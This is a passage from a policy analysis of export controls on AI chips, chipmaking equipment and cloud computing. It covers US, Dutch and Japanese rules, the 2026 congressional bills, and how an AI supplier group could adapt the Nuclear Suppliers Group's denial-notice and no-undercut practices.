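Article 9 of the European Union's dual-use regulation lets member states list extra goods for control. The Netherlands used it in June 2023 for chipmaking equipment. Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law to require licences for 23 types of equipment. These powers existed before the United States asked its allies to act, so CSIS concluded that gaps in the law could not fully explain why the allies had done less. Their willingness to act and their capacity to enforce controls also mattered.

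The narrower powers leave gaps. If a Chinese factory making advanced chips cannot buy a listed Dutch machine, it may still be able to order unlisted Dutch parts and hire Dutch engineers. An American company would need a licence to supply such parts or engineers.

China has been building similar powers. Its 2020 export control law covers any use likely to endanger its national security, and in October 2024 the government created its own list of restricted foreign buyers.

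### Why new controls bypass the Wassenaar Arrangement

Adding an item to a Wassenaar list requires every member's consent, and there is usually only one opportunity a year to get it. CSIS estimated that the whole process can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. Russia is a member, and Western governments have been trying to restrict its access to technology since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They would therefore need Russia's consent to new controls that might harm it.

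Expelling Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement would not remove every obstacle, because the founding document rules out directing the arrangement against "any state or group of states". Wassenaar could list a type of chip for all destinations, but it could not adopt a rule specifically for China like the American chip controls of October 2022. China and Taiwan are not members, so a new listing would not bind them.

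Like-minded governments have responded by adding the same items to their own national lists, an informal approach called "Wassenaar minus one" that Russia cannot block. But each government chooses its own wording, starting date and standard for refusing a licence, and these differences affected the first large attempt to match the American controls.

### The understanding with Japan and the Netherlands

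After the October 2022 controls took effect, an American official told Reuters that they would become less effective over time if other countries did not join. In March 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments announced their own controls on chipmaking equipment, as part of a reported deal with the United States. Japan began enforcing its rules in July and the Netherlands in September.

Chinese companies stockpiled chipmaking equipment before the agreed controls took effect. A Financial Times analysis of customs data, cited by CSIS, found that China imported $5 billion of this equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. An agreement to refuse exports can increase sales in the short term if buyers hear about it months before it applies.

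Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export controls, testified to the Senate in February 2023 that the deal did not stop Dutch and Japanese citizens from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, did not name particular Chinese buyers, and did not cover items for making chip production equipment in China. Companies in both countries could therefore still sell China things that their American competitors could not. American officials generally presumed that they would refuse a controlled chip sale to China, but Reuters reported that Japan would not apply such a presumption to its equipment.

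The Netherlands and Japan also took a commercial and diplomatic risk. China's ambassador to the Netherlands had warned that Dutch alignment with the United States would have consequences. Park (2026) reports in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that some Japanese politicians and business leaders feared provoking China and hurting companies that depended on Chinese customers.

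According to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026), the Netherlands has tightened its controls several times since 2023. But by November 2026, the Dutch government was publicly opposing an American bill that would force it to go further.

### American rules on foreign-made products

The United States does not always need an ally's consent, because some of its rules apply to goods made abroad. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, a foreign-made product can require an American licence if it was made with American technology, software or equipment. In December 2024 the United States extended the rule to certain foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin chip, and counted chips made with American machines as American. CSIS concluded that this covered effectively every chip in the world.

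Suppose a South Korean company wants to sell a Chinese factory a machine that is covered by the rule and contains an ordinary control chip from a plant that uses American tools. Even if South Korea allows the sale, American law requires the company to get an American licence before shipping. South Korea can seek an exemption for its companies by adopting equivalent controls.

This rule gives the United States a power that no NSG member has over another. Russia could license fuel for Tarapur over the objections of 32 governments, whereas an Asian or European toolmaker can face American penalties for a sale its own government approved. The rule also lets the United States act without waiting for consensus.

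Allies lose sales, and they also lose control over their own trade policy. The dispute has intensified over the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) explains that the bill would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions on exporting and servicing chipmaking equipment. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment.

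Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament on 26 November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". He said his government would ask the US administration not to enforce the US chip export control bill if it became law. Four days later, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maros Sefcovic, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls had no leakage.

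The European objection is partly commercial. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, and two of its main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. But the bill's supporters can point to the gaps Wolf described, some of which European governments could have closed themselves. The threat of American controls gives those governments a reason to close them, but it may also make them less willing to cooperate later.

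### The diffusion rule and the H200

American policy has changed several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips. It also created the first American control on model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allies. The formal withdrawal came only on 19 November 2026 and removed the entry for model weights from the control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

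Meanwhile, the administration relaxed controls on exports of some chips to China. From 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and stay below a limit on memory speed. TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes.

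To qualify for this review, an exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers. Its shipments of the chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. A laboratory in the United States must test samples before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

The U.S. government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the licensing bureau, had pressed staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Yet Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

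Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's product family then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October, but by mid-November the company had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia gave no reason. China had been restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The quarter's $2.4 billion works out to only $4,000 for each of those chips, far below their price, so most of them were probably not included in that total.

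Both the Chinese and American governments thus limited the trade. In the nuclear cases, the buyer's government wanted the reactors and fuel, so the trade depended only on whether suppliers would refuse.

### Renting chips in other countries

American export controls long let foreign companies use chips remotely without importing them. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an official opinion of January 2009, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a Malaysian data centre that it could not have bought for one in China.

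The company could not legally avoid the controls by having a foreign subsidiary buy the chips. The United States had required licences for sales to such subsidiaries since November 2023, and it confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied despite the confusion over the diffusion rule (Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)). Renting chips avoided this requirement because an unrelated company could own them.

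The rule of 19 November 2026 addresses this by requiring a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. A centre using chips at the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 TPP would cross that threshold with 572 of them. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to linked centres that share their work. A centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence, and existing providers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one.

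The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to prevent customers from using data centres in third countries to get around controls on physical shipments. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, to reduce the risk that buyers divert them, but exempts many American-owned operations. Morrison Foerster pointed out that the US government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge.

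Customers may also divide their orders. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 chips at the ceiling by taking 500 from each of ten unconnected centres. Each centre would stay below the threshold if it had no other such customers. Tang and Tran (2026) warned of this problem in February in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. Experts they consulted suggested that thresholds might need to be ten times lower to catch work divided among ten clusters. Cloud companies might then have to collect more information about ordinary researchers and businesses, and compare activity across their accounts.

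### Smuggled chips

Some chips reach China without a licence. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, since it does not help Nvidia avoid tighter rules, but it does not show how many chips are involved. Tang and Tran also cite cases where Chinese companies appear to have obtained advanced chips through intermediaries.

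Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track chips for American government audits. Tang and Tran describe the available location checks as accurate to within a few hundred miles. That is enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in northern China, but it may not show which side of a nearby border a chip is on. In February, Nvidia's location software appeared to work only on its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200's.

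Smuggling limits what governments could learn by sharing licence refusals. A smuggler does not apply for a licence under the real buyer's name, so there may be no refusal to report.

### Sharing refusals and promises not to undercut

Public sources do not establish whether the United States, Japan and the Netherlands notify one another when they refuse AI-related licences. Wolf describes the controls each country would adopt under the 2023 deal, but mentions neither denial notifications nor a no-undercut commitment like the NSG's. The governments may still have such arrangements in confidence, as NSG members exchange their denial notifications confidentially.

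Older arrangements apply to part of the trade. Wassenaar members report when they refuse to export items on its dual-use list, but this reporting does not cover chips or machines that are only on national lists.

The EU's binding duty to consult probably covers more of it, because the Dutch equipment controls rest on the same regulation. But the duty applies only once a company applies for a licence. If the Netherlands refused a licence for a machine that Germany did not control, a German company could sell a similar one without applying, and no German official would have to check for the Dutch refusal.

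Published American policy gives other governments some of the information they would get from a denial notification. When the United States announces a presumption of refusal for every Chinese buyer of a certain chip, Japan knows without a separate notice that the United States will probably refuse the next application. Case-by-case review of the H200 makes individual notices more useful, because Japanese officials can no longer infer from the published policy which buyers the United States considers dangerous.

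### Evidence of replacement sales

The available evidence of replacement sales covers whole categories of goods and does not link a particular refused order to a later sale by another country's company. The closest evidence is the rise in Chinese equipment imports from the Netherlands and Japan in 2023. Some of those machines may have replaced American ones, but Chinese factories were also buying ahead of the Dutch and Japanese controls, and the customs totals do not show how much of the rise came from each.

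According to CSIS, before October 2022 Chinese companies obtained controlled American equipment, components and spare parts from partners in other countries without an American licence. Because these partners were reselling American goods, the remedy was to extend American law to them.

In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of three groups of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese companies legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries and kept supplying their customers. The chemicals were not specific to AI, but the case shows that an export control can fail when suppliers can move production abroad.

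Chip designers have also made substitutes for their own restricted products. After the first American controls, Nvidia sold China slightly slower chips. The US government judged that these could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones, and restricted them too in October 2023.

American licensing rules also allow for foreign competition. Under one provision on chipmaking and supercomputing, officials review an application case by case when a foreign-made item performs the same function and does not need an American licence. If a Japanese machine meets that description, an American company is more likely to get approval, because a refusal may only send the order to the Japanese competitor. An ally's decision not to control a machine can therefore weaken the American control.

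### Bills before Congress

In July 2026 members of Congress moved to add three export control measures to the annual defence bill, which Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described as a new escalation in the rivalry with China. Besides the MATCH Act, they are:

- the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access to advanced chips and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips
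- the Chip Security Act, under which the Commerce Department would have to make companies track where their exported AI chips are, or keep checks on the stock

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, called the endorsement significant. Faisal reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach the measures to the defense bill, but Congress had not yet passed the package. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being completely banned from doing so.

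### Whether the controls work

Critics argue that the United States has not decided what the controls are for. Tang and Tran ask whether the aim is to cap China's AI capability, slow its progress or influence how it develops. They think the H200 policy serves none of these aims well. It gives Chinese developers computing power they lack, while China keeps developing its own chips and so does not become dependent on American ones. They cite an estimate that the policy would allow China to buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips China is expected to make in 2026.

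That estimate is also evidence against the claim that controls are useless. If Chinese factories could make fewer than half a million comparable chips in 2026, refusing a million H200s would withhold a large amount of computing that China could not quickly replace. This supports stricter controls rather than the decision to approve the sales. The US government says its conditions will keep exports from harming American supply or letting China's computing capabilities exceed those of the United States. Tang and Tran doubt that officials can check how buyers use the chips once they are in China.

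Critics also often cite the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that the controls have failed. CSIS notes that DeepSeek reportedly trained one leading model on chips it had stockpiled before October 2022, and a later one, R1, on Nvidia's H800, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023. These models show that controls came too late, or set the performance limit too high, to stop DeepSeek from getting the chips it needed. They are weaker evidence of what happens when a buyer cannot get such chips at all.

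Park criticizes the controls on different grounds, arguing that they impose uneven costs on allied economies and that disagreements within the US government over selling Nvidia chips to China make its commitment less credible. The H200 decision strengthens this argument, since the United States approved sales by a US chip designer while pressing the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their toolmakers further. The US government can answer that a chip is less valuable to China than a machine that can make many chips. That is a reason to treat the goods differently, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still bear a cost that Nvidia was allowed to avoid.

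## Applying the nuclear suppliers' rules to AI exports

No formal group of suppliers coordinates controls on AI chips, chipmaking equipment and computing services. Since 2022 several authors have proposed creating one, or negotiating a treaty with the same effect. They usually draw on the NPT and CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and 16 allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. These writers mention the NSG mainly as a precedent and say little about how its working rules would apply.

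### Proposals for an AI supplier group

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would refuse large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not comply with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. A country that later complied could buy again. The NPT and the IAEA are the main models for the agreement, and the NSG appears mostly in a footnote.

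The agreement would begin with a registry of advanced chips, each with its own identity number. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the registry. Random audits would follow, and if a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible. Members would then have a record of completed sales, which the NSG has never had for dual-use goods.

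*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes combining export controls like CoCom's with domestic safety regulation and a promise to share the benefits of AI with poorer members. International experts and other members would check each country's compliance. Unlike in the NSG, a country that broke the rules would risk expulsion.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, Wolf and Weinstein (2022) called for a new regime of "techno-democracies", because Russia could block decisions in the existing regimes, including any decision to remove it. To encourage countries to join, the United States would stop applying most of its controls on foreign-made goods to members' exports. Bhandari's *COCOM 2.0* (2024) also explores a regime based on CoCom. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* narrows the idea to six suppliers of chipmaking equipment.

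*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop every country, including the United States and China, from building AI much more capable than humans. The treaty would permit most chip sales between members, but sales of chipmaking equipment, even to another member, would need the agreement of both the United States and China.

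| Proposal | Members | What they would refuse | How they would decide | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The United States and its allies, probably without China | Large quantities of advanced chips for countries without approved safeguards | Not specified | NPT, IAEA |
| O'Keefe | Democratic allies at first, with most states free to join | Chips, large-scale cloud computing and high-risk model weights for non-members | Negotiated standards, no voting rule | CoCom, NPT, IAEA |
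| Wolf and Weinstein | Technologically advanced democracies | Goods, buyers and uses that the existing regimes cannot cover | Not specified | CoCom |
| Just Security | The United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan | Chipmaking equipment for China | Not specified | CoCom |
| Scher and colleagues | As many countries as possible, led by the United States and China | Chips and chipmaking equipment for non-members | Consensus between the United States and China | Arms control treaties, with the NSG and CoCom as trade precedents |

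Two other proposals are less detailed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and names the NSG and the Australia Group as examples of how governments coordinate such controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a council under the G7, the OECD or the UN decide which buyers may have which chips, and how many.

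Anyone who wants rules for reporting refusals or consulting before a competing sale has to infer most of them from the nuclear group's experience.

### Denial notices when a buyer splits its order

Suppose the United States belongs to an AI supplier group, refuses to license the export of 10,000 chips to a company, and notifies the other members. The company then places twenty orders of 500 chips each through resellers in five other member countries, with four orders in each country.

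An NSG denial notice can work for a lathe because the engineering firm needs to get a whole machine from some supplier. A notice about AI chips would be harder to match to a later order, because a buyer can divide the order almost as finely as it likes and place it through resellers. A licensing officer who searched the notices for a reseller's name would find nothing, and the quantity would not match either. Searching for the type of chip would help little, because universities, hospitals and cloud companies order the same one.

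The notice would therefore have to name the company's ultimate owner, and every reseller would have to state whom it was buying for. Members would also have to add up the orders linked to that owner. If they agreed to consult once the total passed 1,000 chips, the result would depend on what they counted:

| What each government counts | Chips the company gets before anyone consults |
|---|---|
| Each order separately | 10,000 |
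| All orders in its own country | 5,000 |
| All orders in the group, shared only after approval | Up to 5,000, if the resellers apply on the same day |
| All applications in the group, shared when they arrive | 1,000 |

In the second case, each of the five governments approves two orders and stops at the third. Only the last method holds the company to 1,000 chips, but it requires members to share pending applications as well as refusals. NSG members were reluctant to share even approvals. A shared database could limit what members reveal by showing other members only the applications whose owner matched an active notice.

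This design is an inference, but parts of it have precedents. The American diffusion rule of 2025, which the government never enforced, counted total processing performance (TPP) against country quotas and considered where a buyer's ultimate parent company was headquartered, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid members to break up a group of chips or move loose chips between sites to escape monitoring. American licences for H200 sales to China already require exporters to identify downstream users, as Tang and Tran explain.

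The ownership declaration is the weak point, because a reseller can lie or a shell company can hide the owner, and the orders are then added to the wrong total or to none. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024, equivalent to 280 orders of 500. Notices could expose some disguised orders, but they would not catch chips that smugglers shipped without applying for a licence. Belfield's registry and audits would be more useful against those shipments.

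The company could also rent 500 chips from each of twenty unconnected data centres. Each centre could stay below the American licensing threshold, as in the earlier example of ten centres.

A notice about rented computing would need to record the length of the rental as well as the number of chips. Renting 500 chips for twenty months provides as much total computing as renting 10,000 for one month. But twenty separate groups of 500 chips are less useful for training one large model than a single group of 10,000, because training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. A simple total would therefore overstate the risk of some split rentals.

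Cloud rentals are easier to control than chip shipments in one respect. Tang and Tran point out that cloud companies already measure usage for billing and can cut off a customer in real time. If officials discover the hidden owner a month later, they can still stop the service, whereas the buyer already has a shipped chip.

### What counts as the same sale

The NSG's test for a no-undercut consultation is whether the second sale is for a "similar item", which is hard to judge for chips. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that Nvidia's H20, which it designed for the Chinese market, is about one-sixth as powerful as the H200. If one member refused to sell a company 10,000 H200s and another sold it 60,000 chips like the H20, the company would get roughly the same computing power from a different product.

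A better test would compare the total computing power each sale would give the owner. Members could agree to consult before any sale that would provide more than a tenth of the computing power another member had refused to sell. Here, the threshold would be 1,000 H200s or 6,000 of the weaker chips. This test is an inference, and it is imperfect because it ignores memory speed and the extra space, power and wiring that 60,000 of the weaker chips need compared with 10,000 H200s.

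Chipmaking equipment has no comparable unit. Just Security describes how Chinese companies used older lithography machines to make more advanced chips than they normally could, by printing each layer in several passes. Two machines with different specifications can therefore serve the same purpose. It would make more sense to ask whether the second machine would help the buyer make the chips that the first government wanted to keep it from making.

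The government that refused a sale may also reverse its decision. When the United States approved H20 sales to China in 2025, Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies warned that the decision could backfire the next time Washington asked allies to restrict their own exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Approvals of H20 Chips Seen as Hurting Export Control Talks* (2025). An AI group could require a member to warn the others before relaxing a refusal they had followed, so that the member's own companies did not get a head start.

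That rule would be hard to enforce against the United States, because its allies have no power over Nvidia comparable to the power American law gives the United States over their makers of chipmaking equipment.

### Downloadable model weights

A no-undercut commitment is useful only if each new buyer needs a supplier's consent, and nobody needs consent to download published model weights. Suppose Britain refuses to let a company transfer a private model to a foreign buyer, and a French developer then publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The buyer can download them without a licence from France, and consulting Britain afterwards would not recover the copies.

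The diffusion rule did not solve this problem, because its control on model weights exempted those that developers had published. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that the exemption gave countries with limited access to American technology a reason to favour open models.

A supplier group could ask members to consult each other before a developer first published a very capable model. But governments would then need the power to stop a company from publishing at home, which goes well beyond licensing exports. A developer outside the group, such as DeepSeek, could still publish a similar model.

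Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent people from using weights that are already public, but they would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train those models further. Controls on chips can therefore restrict some uses of published weights, even after it is too late to control the weights themselves.

A licence can still matter for private weights, but perhaps only once, because a buyer with a copy of a model can make more copies and needs nothing further from the developer. A reactor buyer, by contrast, needs fuel and parts for decades, which gives the supplier later chances to refuse.

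### Whether China should be a member

Like the NSG in the 1990s, an AI group would have to decide how much it wanted China as a member. This time, China is also the main country its likely members want to restrict.

| | China inside, under consensus | China outside |
|---|---|---|
| New controls | China can block them | Members can adopt them without China |
| A finding that China broke a rule | China can block it | China has accepted no rule to break |
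| Buyers that members refuse | China must consult before selling | China can sell freely |
| Denial notices | China sees them, including those about Chinese companies | China does not see them |

The last row has no close parallel in the nuclear case, where most refusals concerned countries outside the group. If the United States told China which Chinese companies it suspected of hiding behind resellers, those companies could change resellers.

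China probably has little power to undercut members on chips for now, because its factories don't make enough advanced chips even for its own developers. It will have more if production grows. O'Keefe warns that leaving China out would seriously weaken the proposed group if China builds an independent chip industry. James Lewis, in CEPA's *The MATCH Act and Multilateral Cooperation*, recalls that governments could leave China out of the Wassenaar Arrangement in the 1990s because it was still a small producer, and argues that this is no longer true.

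Belfield nevertheless expects China to stay out because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives China the same veto as the United States. The proposals treat China so differently because they have different purposes. China has no reason to join a group meant to keep chips from it, but it might join one that limited every member's most dangerous AI development. It might also join one that kept such technology from terrorists and from governments that both China and the United States distrust, and neither limit would work well without China.

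American policy was moving towards separate blocs in 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, describes a draft letter warning 35 countries that had signed American-led AI statements that they could not also join China's rival framework. The partners may not all want to choose. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* notes that some see China as a business opportunity and others as a competitor or an adversary.

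As a compromise, the group might leave China outside but negotiate a separate promise with it about a short list of third-country buyers, though this is also an inference. Each side would consult the other before supplying anyone on the list. China would gain no veto and see no notices about its own companies, but it would have accepted a rule that the others could hold it to.

### Consensus, voting or a small group

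The NSG's experience suggests that a large group that decides by consensus would update its controls too slowly for AI. If each member objects independently to 2 per cent of proposals, as assumed earlier, a group the size of Wassenaar, with 42 members, would pass 43 per cent of them. A group of six would pass 89 per cent, or more than 99 per cent if five votes were enough. These figures again show only the direction of the effect, because in practice members often object to the same proposals.

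When supply is so concentrated, a majority may be unable to enforce its vote. Five governments could vote to restrict the most advanced lithography machines over Dutch objections, but the machines are made in Dutch factories and only the Netherlands can license their export from there. If it ignored the vote, the rule would have no effect. A workable version might let a qualified majority add an item only if that majority included the governments that license most of the item's supply. Importers could then not outvote the only exporter, and a member that made none of the item could no longer block the control.

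A small group avoids much of this problem because nearly every member is an important supplier. But it leaves out countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where data centres can rent out chips and resellers can pass them on. The six suppliers would have to make sales to those countries conditional on responsible behaviour. The excluded countries would then have to follow rules they had no part in making, a complaint developing countries already make about the NSG.

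In November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration under Pax Silica, an American initiative to protect AI supply chains. The declaration provides for five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. It could grow into a small supplier group, but it does not yet commit its signatories to refusing any sale.

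Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change certain limits immediately if waiting for agreement would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. An AI supplier group could use the same method when a company released a chip designed to fall just below a control. The new control would restrict shipments of the chip during the month members had to negotiate.

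The group would need a separate voting rule for finding that a member has broken the group's rules. If only the accused government were excluded from the vote, one ally could still block the finding, as Tarapur showed. Requiring the agreement of all members except the accused and one other would prevent that. A finding alone would not stop the sale, so the group would also have to agree in advance on a consequence, such as suspending the member's access to denial notices.

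CoCom had stronger outside support. According to Just Security, the Battle Act, an American law of 1951, threatened to end all military, economic and financial aid to any country that allowed controlled exports to the Soviet bloc. American controls on foreign-made products could put similar pressure on allies over AI exports, but an ally that joins under threat may resist the next rule more strongly.

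### Contracts signed before a supplier joins

Every new member of an AI group would have customers already, and its companies would have promised them deliveries. The group would need an exemption for older contracts, but the NSG's version let China keep selling reactors to Pakistan for two decades. Each weakness in that clause suggests a safeguard:

| Weakness at Chashma | Safeguard for AI exports | Basis |
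|---|---|---|
| No agreed public list of exempt projects | A closed list of named contracts | Congressman Tom Lantos asked for exact terms in 2004 |
| A cooperation treaty that named no quantity | Fixed numbers of chips and a limit on total computing power | Inference |
| A treaty with no end date | A last delivery date for each contract | Inference |
| An agreement signed after China applied but before it joined | A cut-off on the day the government applies | Inference |
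| No agreement among members, so the sale went ahead | No exemption unless members agree that the list covers the sale | Inference |

Suppose China applies to join an AI export group after promising 20,000 chips to a customer that the members refuse to supply. Before admitting China, the members see the contract and put it on the list. The entry names the seller, the buyer and the chip model, sets the last delivery for 31 December 2029, and allows repairs only to those chips.

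The limit on computing power matters because the seller may want to replace the promised chips with newer ones. If each of the 20,000 chips has a TPP of 15,840, the figure Scher and colleagues give for Nvidia's H100, the contract covers a total TPP of 316.8 million. The seller could therefore deliver only 10,000 newer chips with twice the TPP.

An early cut-off would also discourage last-minute deals. Chinese companies stockpiled some older Dutch lithography machines until these began to require a licence in September 2024, as Just Security reports. Governments could reduce such stockpiling by exempting only contracts signed before a control was publicly announced. Companies would object to losing orders they had legally accepted after the announcement, and governments might have to compensate them.

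The final safeguard would make the most difference. At Chashma, disagreement among the members favoured China. Under the new rule, China would need consensus to add a contract to the list, so disagreement would block the addition. Contracts already on the list would stay exempt, which would protect China from a hostile member trying to cancel them.

The disadvantage is that a supplier might decline to join on such terms. But the other suppliers lose their best chance to set limits once it joins, as they did with China in 2004.

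### How far the nuclear analogy holds

The most serious difference is that no international agency inspects data centres. NSG members can make full-scope safeguards a condition of sale because the IAEA already carries out the inspections, at more than 700 declared facilities by Scher and colleagues' count. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), chip export controls assume that governments can check how buyers use chips after a sale, detect diversion through other countries, and stop buyers from pooling weaker chips or renting equivalent computing. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

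An AI group could therefore copy the procedures NSG suppliers follow with each other more easily than the main condition they set for buyers. Belfield proposes a new agency to fill the gap. O'Keefe cautions that nuclear inspection took decades to develop and that AI would need new methods.

AI products also change faster than nuclear ones. The IAEA formally publishes changes to the NSG's lists every three years, while Belfield notes that a generation of chips can fall behind within years or even months. Such rapid change makes an outdated list more harmful, but it also makes refusing an export more effective, because a country's stockpiled chips will soon be old. By contrast, Pakistan can expect 60 years of electricity from the Chashma-5 reactor.

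*Superintelligence Strategy* compares the amount of computing power behind a model to the amount of fissile material in a bomb, and cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing that developers use and benchmark performance. The comparison supports counting chips, but it weakens over time because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing each year, while the amount of uranium a bomb needs changes little. Limits on computing would have to keep falling to have the same effect.

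Refusing to sell chips also costs more than refusing to sell nuclear goods, and it does more harm to ordinary users. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in one quarter of 2026 came to half the price of the Chashma-5 reactor. O'Keefe observes that AI chips have far more beneficial uses than highly enriched uranium. Nuclear suppliers also had a shared standard in the NPT, under which nearly every buyer had promised not to build a bomb. No treaty contains a similar promise about advanced AI.

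Lewis goes further and doubts that chips are a chokepoint at all, because China can build modern weapons with chips a decade behind the best. This objection is strong against controls meant to hold back China's conventional forces, but weaker against controls on training the most capable AI models, which takes thousands of recent chips.

The analogy with the NSG is most helpful where a few companies control supply. Belfield cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the NSG's list, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues. Controlling AI chip exports could therefore take only a few governments, rather than the dozens needed in the nuclear trade, and fewer suppliers outside the group could fill an order that a member had refused.

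Large buyers are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 advanced chips are easy to find and that intelligence agencies could probably locate those with 10,000. They are unsure whether those with 1,000 could be found, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. So the company that split its order into lots of 500 would have made its chips harder to find, as well as making its applications harder to match.
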